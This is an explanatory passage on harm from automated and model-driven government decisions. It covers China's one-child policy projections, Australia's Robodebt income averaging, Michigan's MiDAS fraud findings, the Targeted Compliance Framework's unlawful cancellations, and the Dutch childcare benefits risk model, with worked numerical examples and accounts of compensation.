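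In 1984 the government gave way to rural anger and allowed many village couples a second child if their first was a girl. It tightened enforcement again in 1991, when it made local officials' promotions depend on meeting birth targets. Officials under pressure reported false figures, as they had for grain harvests in the 1950s, and many Chinese demographers did not believe a 1995 survey that put fertility at 1.4 births per woman.

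The 1984 concession to the demand for sons allowed many couples whose first child was a girl to have one more child. If 1,000 couples are equally likely to have boys and girls, their first births produce 500 boys and 500 girls. The 500 couples with girls then have 250 more of each, for a total of 750 boys and 750 girls, so the rule alone doesn't change the sex ratio. But if 50 of the 1,000 couples, or one in five of those expecting a second girl, end the pregnancy and later have a boy, the total becomes 800 boys and 700 girls, or 114 boys for every 100 girls.

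Normally, about 103 to 106 boys are born for every 100 girls. *The Experiment of Eight Million People* (Riley, 2017) reports that China's ratio rose above 120, and Udayavani, an Indian news outlet, gives 130 for some provinces. The imbalance came mostly from sex-selective abortion, though some families killed or abandoned infant girls. Researchers disagree about when it began. Guo and colleagues review one study that finds the 1970s campaign had already led to hundreds of thousands of missing girls, and another that finds no significant effect on births in that decade.

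### Why the decline is hard to reverse

A population replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children each. If they have one, each generation is 48 per cent (1/2.1) as large as the one before.

| Children per woman | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 71 | 51 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 48 | 23 |

In the bottom row, 23 young people have 48 parents and 100 grandparents to support. Repealing a birth limit would not quickly restore the earlier numbers, because the women who would have had the missing children were never born. If the women among the 23 go back to having 2.1 children each, the next generation will also number 23. They would need about 4.4 children each to bring it back to 48 in a single generation, and more than nine each to bring it back to 100.

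A shortage of girls makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer potential mothers. When 106 boys are born for every 100 girls, nearly 49 per cent of babies are girls. At 120 boys, the share falls to about 45 per cent, and the fertility needed for replacement rises from 2.1 to about 2.2 children per woman. Song's formula for the critical rate includes the sex ratio, so the policy changed one of the inputs to his calculation.

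The government allowed couples a second child in 2013 if either parent was an only child, and extended this to all couples in 2015. Officials had expected the first change to bring one to two million extra births, but fewer than 15 per cent of eligible couples applied. Fertility rose only from 1.67 in 2011 to 1.80 in 2017, mostly because older couples had a child they had put off. The government raised the limit to three children in 2021 and introduced childcare subsidies and a free year of preschool in 2025. Annual births were between 16 and 20 million from 2011 to 2017 but had fallen below 10 million by 2022.

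China's population began to shrink in 2022, though in 2019 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had expected it to grow until 2029. In *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations*, Zhang (2025) puts the population at 1.41 billion in 2024 and calculates that it would fall to around 400 million after 2083 if birth and death rates stayed at their 2023 levels. That is far below the 700 million that Song's group thought China should not exceed at about that time. Scientific American's *China's Population Could Shrink to Half by 2100* cites a United Nations projection of a slower decline, to 1.3 billion in 2050 and 770 million in 2100. Sun, in the *South China Morning Post*, cites a YuWa Population Research Institute forecast that the median age will reach 50 by 2050.

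### How much the policy changed

Most of the fall in China's fertility came before the one-child policy. Women had close to six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1980. Whyte and colleagues calculate that at least 70 per cent of the decline between 1970 and the mid-2010s happened in that first decade, under a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. That campaign was also coercive. Its workers tracked women's menstrual cycles and pressed them to have abortions. How much of the decline the campaign caused is still disputed. Guo and colleagues compare two estimates, one attributing about half of the 1970s fall to government enforcement and the other about 30 per cent.

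Chinese officials nevertheless credited the one-child policy with preventing 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the figure to a study done in the late 1990s for the national birth-planning commission. Its analysts fitted a straight line to China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. They counted the difference between projected and actual births as births prevented, which came to 338 million since 1970. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which excluded the 1970s, when the birth rate fell most steeply.

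The straight-line projection gave China a birth rate of 28.4 per thousand people in 1998. Whyte and colleagues compared this with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory birth control. By 1998 the average birth rate in those countries had fallen to 22 per thousand. In a population of 1.2 billion, the difference is nearly 8 million births a year that probably would not have happened even without the policy. The comparison is imperfect, but China's economy grew much faster than those of the 16 countries, so its birth rate might well have fallen further than theirs. China's Confucian neighbours in East Asia also reached very low fertility, with economic growth and voluntary programmes.

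The policy may also have changed how many children people consider normal. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2023) blames it for making one child or none the social norm, and cites a survey in which Chinese women intended to have 1.64 children on average, and those born after 2000 only 1.48. But the article's figure for Hong Kong, which never had a one-child policy, is lower, at 1.41.

### How decisive Song was

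The publisher of *Just One Child* summarizes Greenhalgh's thesis by saying that engineers "hijacked" population policy. In her 2005 article, she argues that Song's work broke a political deadlock and persuaded the leaders that limiting all couples to one child was the only solution. White agrees that the scientists persuaded Deng, but she presents the policy as the culmination of decades of birth planning. By the mid-1970s couples were already hearing the slogan that one child was "not too few", and urban fertility had dropped to about 1.5 children per woman by 1978.

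Whyte and colleagues argue that Song had less influence. China's leaders began to consider a one-child limit in 1978, before they had his projections, and Chen Muhua, the official in charge of birth policy, pushed hard for it. Whyte and colleagues think Song gave a scientific-sounding justification for a policy the leaders already wanted, but they admit that the record of the decision is still unclear. Olsder, who has an obvious interest in the answer, also thinks China would have adopted the policy without his mathematics.

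The timing makes it unlikely that Song gave the leaders the idea. He more plausibly influenced their choice between a one-child and a two-child limit, by making the stricter limit look like the result of calculation and the milder one look risky. If so, the harm attributable to his model is the harm that a two-child limit would have avoided. Much of China's ageing would have happened anyway because of the fall in fertility during the 1970s and economic growth, but the mass sterilizations of 1983 and much of the shortage of girls might not have.

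Whyte and colleagues cite earlier research that found an alternative policy, allowing couples two children with a gap between them, could have brought fertility to replacement level or close to it. From the mid-1980s, the government allowed this in a few rural counties, with about eight million people in total, in Gansu, Hebei, Shanxi and Hubei. Riley found that the pilot was popular and had good demographic and social results, and that national leaders several times came close to extending it. They kept the stricter policy for most of the country until 2015.

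## Debts from averaged income: Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared people's benefit records with their tax records. It spread each person's annual earnings evenly over the year, and the government demanded repayment from anyone who then appeared to have been overpaid. The scheme used a fixed rule and no machine learning. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

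The US state of Michigan had begun making the same mistake in 2013 with a system called MiDAS, which also accused people of fraud.

### From tax record to debt collector

Most working-age benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia). Employers separately reported each worker's total pay for the year to the Australian Taxation Office.

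The department compared recipients' tax records with the income they had reported to Centrelink. A mismatch was weak evidence of an overpayment, because someone who worked for part of the year and claimed benefit for the rest would have wages on her tax record that she never had to report. Before Robodebt, compliance officers could resolve a mismatch by getting payroll records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department sent an automatic letter asking the recipient to explain it. If she did not reply, or could not produce enough evidence, the software averaged her taxed income over the fortnights, recalculated her benefit and issued a debt.

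Services Australia says it averaged income when differences between the records remained unexplained. Failing to reply therefore counted against a person, even if the letter had gone to an old address.

The department started with a pilot, the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, in early 2015, in which staff still worked through the cases. It then moved to an online version and changed the scheme's name and procedures twice more before the end of 2019. According to the Law Society Journal, it was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week shortly before Christmas 2016. Staff had previously carried out about that many reviews in a year.

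People who disputed a debt had to do the work that compliance officers used to do. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* (Schneider, 2023) describes demands for old payslips and bank statements, and letters that gave no phone number or reasons. The department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so a person who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from an employer that had closed years earlier.

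The department collected the debts by taking instalments out of people's current benefits, keeping their tax refunds and hiring private debt collectors. In 2016, Parliament removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors and recommended restoring the limit. It also recommended that officials stop collecting a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows them to continue.

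### Why averaging invents debts

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She then stops working and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year and lists the job as lasting all year. Averaging that income over 26 fortnights gives her A$500 in each, including the 13 when she had no work.

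In this simplified example, benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$300 a fortnight. For an averaged income of A$500, the reduction is

0.5 × (500 − 300) = A$100 a fortnight.

The false debt comes to A$1,300 over her 13 fortnights on benefit. The department's original figures are all correct, but an annual total doesn't show when she earned the money.

Two people might claim income support all year and have the same A$13,000 of earnings on their tax records. One earns A$500 every fortnight and claims a part-payment throughout. The other does seasonal work that pays A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and earns nothing for the rest.

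| | Correct reduction in benefit | Reduction by averaging | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady worker, on benefit all year | A$2,600 | A$2,600 | None |
| Student, on benefit for half the year | A$0 | A$1,300 | A$1,300 too much |
| Seasonal worker, on benefit all year | A$4,550 | A$2,600 | A$1,950 too little |

For the seasonal worker, the correct reduction is A$350 in each of the 13 fortnights when she works. If she reported her earnings honestly, Centrelink has already withheld A$4,550, and averaging would wrongly suggest that the government owes her A$1,950. Averaging is reliable only for people like the steady worker, so it would have passed a test on people with year-round jobs and regular hours. But few people with such jobs claim unemployment or student benefits.

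The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford examined income averaging for the Royal Commission. In his Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he explains that students were especially exposed because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide. A student can work over the summer, then stop work and claim benefits while studying from autumn onwards, all within one tax year. Whiteford also found that averaging contradicted the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

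### Why the warnings did not stop it

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging income in this way was not lawful. The department said the government would have to change the law first. The Department of Human Services, which wanted to run the scheme, needed Social Services to agree before it could put the plan to the cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee in early 2015.

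The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how the plan got past that objection. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging. He knew that automatic averaging would be central to it, and he told investigators that he had reworded the proposal to suggest otherwise. The commission found that he had deliberately misled Social Services and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It did not find that he meant to mislead the cabinet committee, because colleagues may by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new legislation.

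The next chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of her department's first response. In its second response, the department told the Ombudsman that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging, that new legislation was therefore unnecessary, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson knew these statements were misleading, and that this too was serious corrupt conduct.

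The departments received other warnings but did not change the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so people with debts calculated the same way had no way to learn of the ruling. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, but Social Services left the advice in draft. The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations included that the tribunal's successor publish important benefit decisions and that departments either finalize a draft advice within three months or record why they had not.

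According to the Goulburn Post, the Royal Commission found that Christian Porter, then minister for social services, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it held about the scheme. The Commission also accused Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, of using the media to discourage criticism. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was already facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. It had begun as a budget measure, so stopping it would have meant giving up savings the government had already announced.

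Official misconduct and automation both contributed to the harm Robodebt caused. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* puts much of the blame on the public service, where senior officials on fixed-term contracts fear losing their jobs if they displease a minister. Withnell misled a handful of colleagues in 2015, but this alone could not have produced hundreds of thousands of debts. The department could issue them so quickly because it had stopped asking staff to check each one. The Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm.

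Nobody is likely to go to prison over Robodebt. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it by the Royal Commission. It agreed to investigate only after its inspector found that a conflict of interest had compromised the refusal. It cleared four of the six, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. According to Monash Lens, it held that he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. The anti-corruption commission did not refer the other two, Withnell and Wilson, to prosecutors because Australian law bars criminal courts from using the admissions they made to its investigators, and the remaining evidence was too weak.

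### Debts, deaths and compensation

The government counts more people harmed than the trade press does. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims, perhaps because he includes people the department pursued using other evidence as well as averaged income. The debts totaled A$1.73 billion across a little over 400,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. Many people never paid the full amount. When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, it put the money collected at about A$751 million.

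The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after learning of debts under the scheme. It did not estimate how many people had died because of Robodebt, but it was confident there had been other such deaths. Department figures show that 2,030 people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a compliance letter. This number includes deaths from every cause among a very large group of people, so it cannot show how many of them the scheme contributed to, though people sometimes quote it as Robodebt's death toll.

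The government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It later refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2022 it paid about A$112 million under the first class action settlement. Gordon Legal, the claimants' law firm, appealed against that settlement in September 2024. The Federal Court approved a replacement on 23 June 2026. Under the new terms, set out in Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government will pay a further A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs, and up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme.

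Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive the new money. They can take a fixed payment, which Gordon Legal expects to make between October 2026 and March 2027, or ask for an individual assessment, for which payments should start in mid-2028. By then, more than ten years will have passed since some of them received their first letter.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Until August 2015, the agency let it make findings of fraud with no human involved. Employers reported wages to the state every quarter, while people claiming unemployment benefits reported their earnings by the week. When the two didn't match, the software could divide a quarter's wages by 13 and assign an equal share to each week.

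For example, a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. MiDAS spreads her earnings evenly over all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, which makes it look as if she hid $4,000 of earnings while on benefits. Robodebt used the same fixed arithmetic over a longer period.

MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it also issued findings of fraud. Fraud requires intent, which a difference between two wage records cannot show. To establish intent, the agency sent claimants a short online questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer, but many had found work and no longer looked at their agency accounts. The software treated a missing answer as grounds for a finding of fraud. A federal appeals court described this process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*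 (2019), which claimants brought against officials and the companies that had helped build the system.

Michigan's penalties were much harsher than Australia's. Besides repaying the benefit, a claimant could owe a penalty of four times that amount, plus 12 per cent interest. With that penalty, someone told to repay $2,000 would owe $10,000 before interest. The state collected by taking money from wages and seizing tax refunds.

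The agency reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that about 93 per cent were wrong.

In 2017 the agency finished a larger review of 62,784 findings. About 85 per cent of the fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those involving an employee. The difference suggests that staff caught some errors, though they may also have handled different kinds of cases. Even 44 per cent is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. Together, the two rates imply that the state had wrongly accused more than 40,000 people.

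Michigan refunded about $21 million. The claimants also sought damages for the harm the accusations had caused, and the state fought them in court for years. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could sue for a violation of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, while Australia was still piloting Robodebt. Australian officials therefore had an example of what happens when a government averages earnings and treats a failure to reply as an admission, more than a year before they were sending 20,000 notices a week.

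### When the law changed and the code did not

Australia's next failure of this kind, the Targeted Compliance Framework, involved far fewer people and did not average income. Introduced in 2018, it is a largely automated system of fixed rules for penalizing people on unemployment benefit who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. A job seeker gets a demerit for each failure without a valid reason. After five demerits and two checks on whether she can meet the requirements, she enters the "penalty zone". She then loses one week's benefit for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' benefit for the second. At the third, the government cancels her benefit, and she has to reapply and wait four weeks before payments can resume.

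Until April 2022, the law required officials to apply the penalty if a person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancelling the benefit was appropriate. For instance, a job seeker who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might have no reasonable excuse and still not deserve to lose a month's income.

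The software did not change and still cancelled a job seeker's benefit automatically when an official recorded that she had no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the officials did not consider the new question either, and that the cancellations were unlawful.

On 7 April 2022, the law required cancellation after a third failure without an excuse. A day later, it left the decision open for an identical record. This is a case of concept shift, which people usually discuss in relation to learned models but which can affect any rule that a government has put into code.

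The two agencies in charge missed the problem because each group of staff thought another had dealt with it. At the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which wrote the amendment, the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew the system cancelled benefits automatically, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, staff at Services Australia, which made the penalty decisions, asked for details about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, the department repeated that it intended the bill to support existing processes, not change them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again before the government introduced the bill a month later.

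Quality checks did not help because staff checked decisions against what they believed the law to be. The department's tests confirmed that the software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested those rules against the amended law. An independent review by the consultancy Deloitte, completed in June 2025, found that the system had become increasingly unstable. Deloitte could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

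The 2022 law also required the department's head to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of legal safeguards for people using online employment services. The department had a draft when the Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023, but put it aside to wait for the new government-wide rules on automation that the Commission had recommended. More than three years after Parliament required the framework, the department's head had still not issued it.

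Outside lawyers warned the department about the cancellations in September 2023, while advising it on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman considered that the department had chosen to leave the risk with job seekers rather than bear it itself. Another 45 people then lost their benefits automatically under a related rule, which the department paused in September 2024.

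The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* gives the same totals. Some press reports exaggerate the number of people affected. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives 9,642 job seekers, probably because someone read or copied the Ombudsman's 964 together with the footnote mark, 2, directly after it.

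That count covers only one section of the law. Under another section, the government cancels a person's benefits if it has suspended their payments and they do not get back in touch as instructed within four weeks. The Ombudsman acknowledges concerns about these cancellations and cites an analysis in the Guardian, which estimated that more than 300,000 people were illegally cut off. The Ombudsman did not test that figure, but if it is even roughly right, the 964 are a small share of the total.

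Many of the 964 were poorly placed to go without a month's income. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of them, compared with 16 per cent of people using the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. These records were often incomplete. When Services Australia found people unable to meet their requirements in the third quarter of 2024, 61 per cent of those findings depended on information the person had only just disclosed. Even with correct code, officials would still have relied on people to tell a stranger about an illness or a violent partner.

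By 1 December 2025, the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each, close to four weeks of benefit at the basic rate. The department reviewed each case instead of repaying everyone automatically. If it thought a lawful decision would also have ended in cancellation, it invited the job seeker to send more information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this unfair because people had to find evidence up to three years old to correct the government's error. The department's first letter did not include the date of the cancellation.

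In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the department promised that a human decision-maker would consider each person's circumstances before any reduction or cancellation. It resumed cancellations under the four-week contact rule on 26 October 2026.

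## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, Dutch tax officials demanded large repayments from parents who had claimed childcare allowance, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid bill, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families and brought down the government in January 2021. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority's benefits office used a risk score to choose which applications its staff should check. Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, the scoring system used machine learning.

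The Dutch childcare allowance pays part of the cost of registered day care for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96 per cent of the cost for the poorest families and a third for the richest. The tax office pays in advance and works out the correct amount after the year ends, so parents can easily be overpaid and criminals can easily make false claims. In 2013 the Dutch learned that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed allowances in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pressing for a harder line on fraud since 2011, and this case strengthened their demands.

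That year the office began using the risk classification model, and the tax authority set up a team to investigate organized fraud by hand. Either could get a parent into trouble.

### How the model chose applications

Each month, just before the office paid out, the model gave every draft decision a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that the application contained an error. It scored childcare allowance and rent allowance separately. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister, reports an average score of 0.05 and scores below 0.2 for more than 90 per cent of applications.

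For childcare allowance, the inputs included income, existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, the number of children, the type of childcare and its distance from home. Staff proposed these from experience and trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had already judged right or wrong. The computer calculated the cut-off points and weights. For example, if errors had been more common when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home, a longer distance would add to the score. Paying only a small share of the childcare bill often added a lot, because officials had found more errors among parents who did so. Those parents were mostly poor, since the allowance covers most of the bill only for people on low incomes.

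Another input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one raised the score. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry said it included citizenship because of the Bulgarian case and because, in the experience of staff, foreign applicants made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects.

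*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the allowance depends on lawful residence, but the model had no input for this and used citizenship, a cruder measure, instead. The tax authority told the regulator in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for checks, but in April 2019 the head of the benefits office conceded that its answers had been incorrect or incomplete.

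The office removed citizenship from the childcare model in October 2018. But the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) acknowledges that nationality also entered the model through the age of a person's citizen service number. Immigrants usually receive their number later in life than people born in the country, so even without the citizenship data, the number's age would still have partly revealed who had moved there.

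According to the *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 86 per cent of all applicants for childcare benefits had a partner, compared with 23 per cent of those the model selected. Average income was about €38,500 among all applicants and €14,900 among those selected. Some difference was to be expected because people on low incomes receive the largest allowances, but the ministry admitted that it could not rule out bias.

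### What officials saw

Accounts differ on how many applications went to staff. One employee told the data protection authority that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. The office said it checked every application scoring above 0.8, then used any spare capacity to check the next highest. Over the model's lifetime officials received about 26,000 childcare applications, or more than 300 a month, so the figure of 100 cannot be right for the whole period.

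The officials saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. They may well have known that a file was suspicious, however, because the office's computer system recorded these cases under the heading "high risk". Hiding the score therefore might not have kept it from influencing them. An official who knew that a file was suspicious but not why would have had to search all of it for a fault, and could not have told the parent what had caused the check.

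If something looked wrong, the official asked the parent for documents. Parents with new applications waited one to several months for their first payment, while those who had asked for an increase kept receiving the old amount. The official, not the model, then decided whether to grant, cut or stop the allowance.

### How a check could confirm the suspicion

The office trained later versions of the model partly on cases that earlier versions had selected. When an official judged one of those applications to be wrong, it became a training example of a wrong application, and similar applications could then score higher.

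According to the Ministerie van Financiën, officials wrongly corrected allowances when parents did not send documents or when the office failed to record them properly. An application could therefore be labelled incorrect in the training data because documents were missing or badly recorded, even if the application itself was correct.

Suppose officials check 1,000 applications from settled parents and 1,000 from recent immigrants, and that 100 in each group really are wrong. Of the 900 settled parents with correct applications, 5 per cent fail to produce all the papers. Among the immigrants, who may struggle with an official letter in Dutch, 30 per cent fail. If officials count an incomplete reply as an error, the records look like this:

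| | Settled parents | Recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Really wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Correct, but papers incomplete | 45 | 270 |
| Recorded as wrong | 145 | 370 |

A model trained on these records would rate the immigrants about two and a half times as risky, although both groups made the same number of mistakes. The office added some randomly chosen applications to the training data, but that would not help in this example, because officials would misjudge those cases in the same way.

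*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, examined 600 childcare applications that the model had selected. Officials had asked for documents in 448 of them and received no reply or an incomplete one in 221. The law required a reminder before the office could stop an allowance, but staff sent one in only 71 of those 221 cases. Parents challenged the decision in 67 of the 600 cases and won 46 times. The sample contained equal numbers of cases from each type of outcome, so these are not rates for everyone selected, but they show that officials' findings were often wrong when parents contested them.

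Officials could also mark a parent for special treatment, which sent every later application or change straight to a manual check. They did this in 233 of the 600 cases. A parent whom the model had selected once could therefore be checked again without any new suspicion, though officials rarely asked for more evidence in those later checks.

It is harder to show that the loop made the model worse over time. Citizenship is the only input whose history is fairly well known, and its weight fell. The ministry says the model kept receiving correct applications from non-citizens until citizenship no longer helped to predict errors. A runaway loop would have raised that weight, although related inputs such as income or the age of the citizen service number could have gained weight instead.

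Officials cut or stopped the allowance in 60 to 70 per cent of the selected cases. This figure is not a reliable measure of the model's precision, because it comes from the same checks that produced the training labels. A fair test would compare this rate with the rate for randomly chosen applicants and have someone recheck both groups. The office has said it can no longer determine whether the model correctly selected a given person.

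### What a small error cost

Until late 2019, the office applied the law strictly, so a selected parent with a €100 mistake could owe far more than €100. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their whole share of the bill, or whose childcare contract lacked a signature, could lose the entire allowance and have to pay back what they had already received.

Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €12,000 a year and each pays €100 less than its share. One has a low income and receives 96 per cent of the cost, while the other has a high income and receives 33.3 per cent.

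| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance received | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Repayment in proportion to the shortfall | €96 | €33 |
| Repayment under the strict rule | €11,520 | €3,996 |

The strict rule multiplies both debts by 120, and the family with less money owes almost three times as much.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials who considered a parent a fraudster added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default if the debt exceeded €3,000. They did not check whether the parent had meant to deceive anyone. The label barred the parent from a payment plan, so the whole sum was due at once. In the example, a proportionate repayment of €96 would be far below the threshold, but the strict rule puts both families' debts above it.

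The same model also selected people for checks on their rent allowance. Officials attached the label after 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare selections, or about 12 per cent, and after 612 of the 66,828 rent selections, less than 1 per cent. The average reduction was similar, at 45 per cent of the childcare allowance and 42.5 per cent of the rent allowance. Dienst Toeslagen suggests that the fixed debt threshold may explain the higher number of labels in childcare cases. The childcare average also shows that many of the parents the model selected lost only part of their allowance.

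Officials also had a financial reason to be strict. Amnesty reports that the tax authority had to show that its campaign against fraud recovered enough money to cover its costs. In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt, but the strict recoveries continued for more than two years afterward.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". It criticized parliament for passing a law that made so little allowance for hardship, and the administrative courts for upholding a harsh reading that the law did not require. The highest administrative court abandoned that reading in October 2019.

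### Families, children and compensation

Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their jobs, homes or marriages. Statistics Netherlands found that about 70 per cent of the victims had a migration background, and single parents and low-income families were also heavily represented.

Statistics Netherlands also found that the authorities had placed 1,115 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2020. It warned that this did not show that the scandal had caused the placements, since families in financial trouble are more likely to have other problems too. When it later compared victims with similar families, it found no evidence that becoming a victim had made a child protection order more likely. This is a reason not to describe the 1,115 as children whom the benefits office took from their parents. Debt or eviction could still have led to placements in particular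 families, and a comparison of averages could easily miss those cases.

The government promised every recognized victim at least €30,000. By June 2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least that much. About 60 per cent of the recognized victims have since received exactly €30,000 and the rest more, for an average of about €40,400. By the end of 2025, the government had paid a little over €1.7 billion in this compensation. At the average payment, that is about 42,000 recipients, which matches the 2021 figure only by coincidence.

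The recovery operation has a total budget of €11.3 billion over several years, more than six times what parents have received in basic compensation. The *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report, lists the operation's other aims as recognising the injustice, paying for further damage, and helping families move on with their lives.

Officials had finished the full assessments by February 2026. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges that parents who suffered additional damage have been waiting a long time for a final settlement. A committee had advised the government a year earlier on how to speed up their claims. Some of these parents first received a repayment demand more than ten years ago.

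### How much of it the model did

The model did not select most of the scandal's victims. It selected more than 80,000 people for checks on rent or childcare allowance. About 5,500 of them are recognized victims, roughly 13 per cent of the 42,000 or so who have received compensation. The true share may be a little higher, because the 5,500 figure dates from January 2024, before officials had assessed every parent. But some of the 5,500 may have been harmed by a different check, before or after the model selected them.

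The benefits office's own comparison also suggests that the model played a smaller part. It set the 600 childcare cases in the model's group alongside 600 that staff had picked using a much simpler rule, which treated a large allowance as a high risk. Excluding the cases that the researchers had chosen because the parent was a victim, 146 of 500 parents in the model's group were recognized victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the simpler rule's group. Officials had sent even fewer reminders in that group, 14 in 197 cases where the reply was missing or incomplete.

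The office concluded that officials had treated people selected by the model no more harshly than others. Its own staff recorded the data, though two outside professors oversaw the design and results. Because the researchers balanced the two groups by outcome, the study cannot show whether the model led to more cuts than the simple rule. It does suggest that the way a file was selected made little difference to how officials handled it.

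Many other parents came under suspicion through the manual investigations. The team set up in 2013, known by its Dutch initials, CAF, mostly looked for childcare organizations that might be arranging fraud and treated their customers as possible accomplices. In 2017 the national ombudsman condemned the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in one such case.

Nationality also mattered in these investigations. From July 2013, an official could ask for monthly lists of applicants by nationality to look for sudden increases in claims from one group. After a tip-off about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials used database searches and spreadsheets to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials also wrote of an "Antillean nest" when discussing families with Caribbean roots, so the prejudice did not depend on a learned model.

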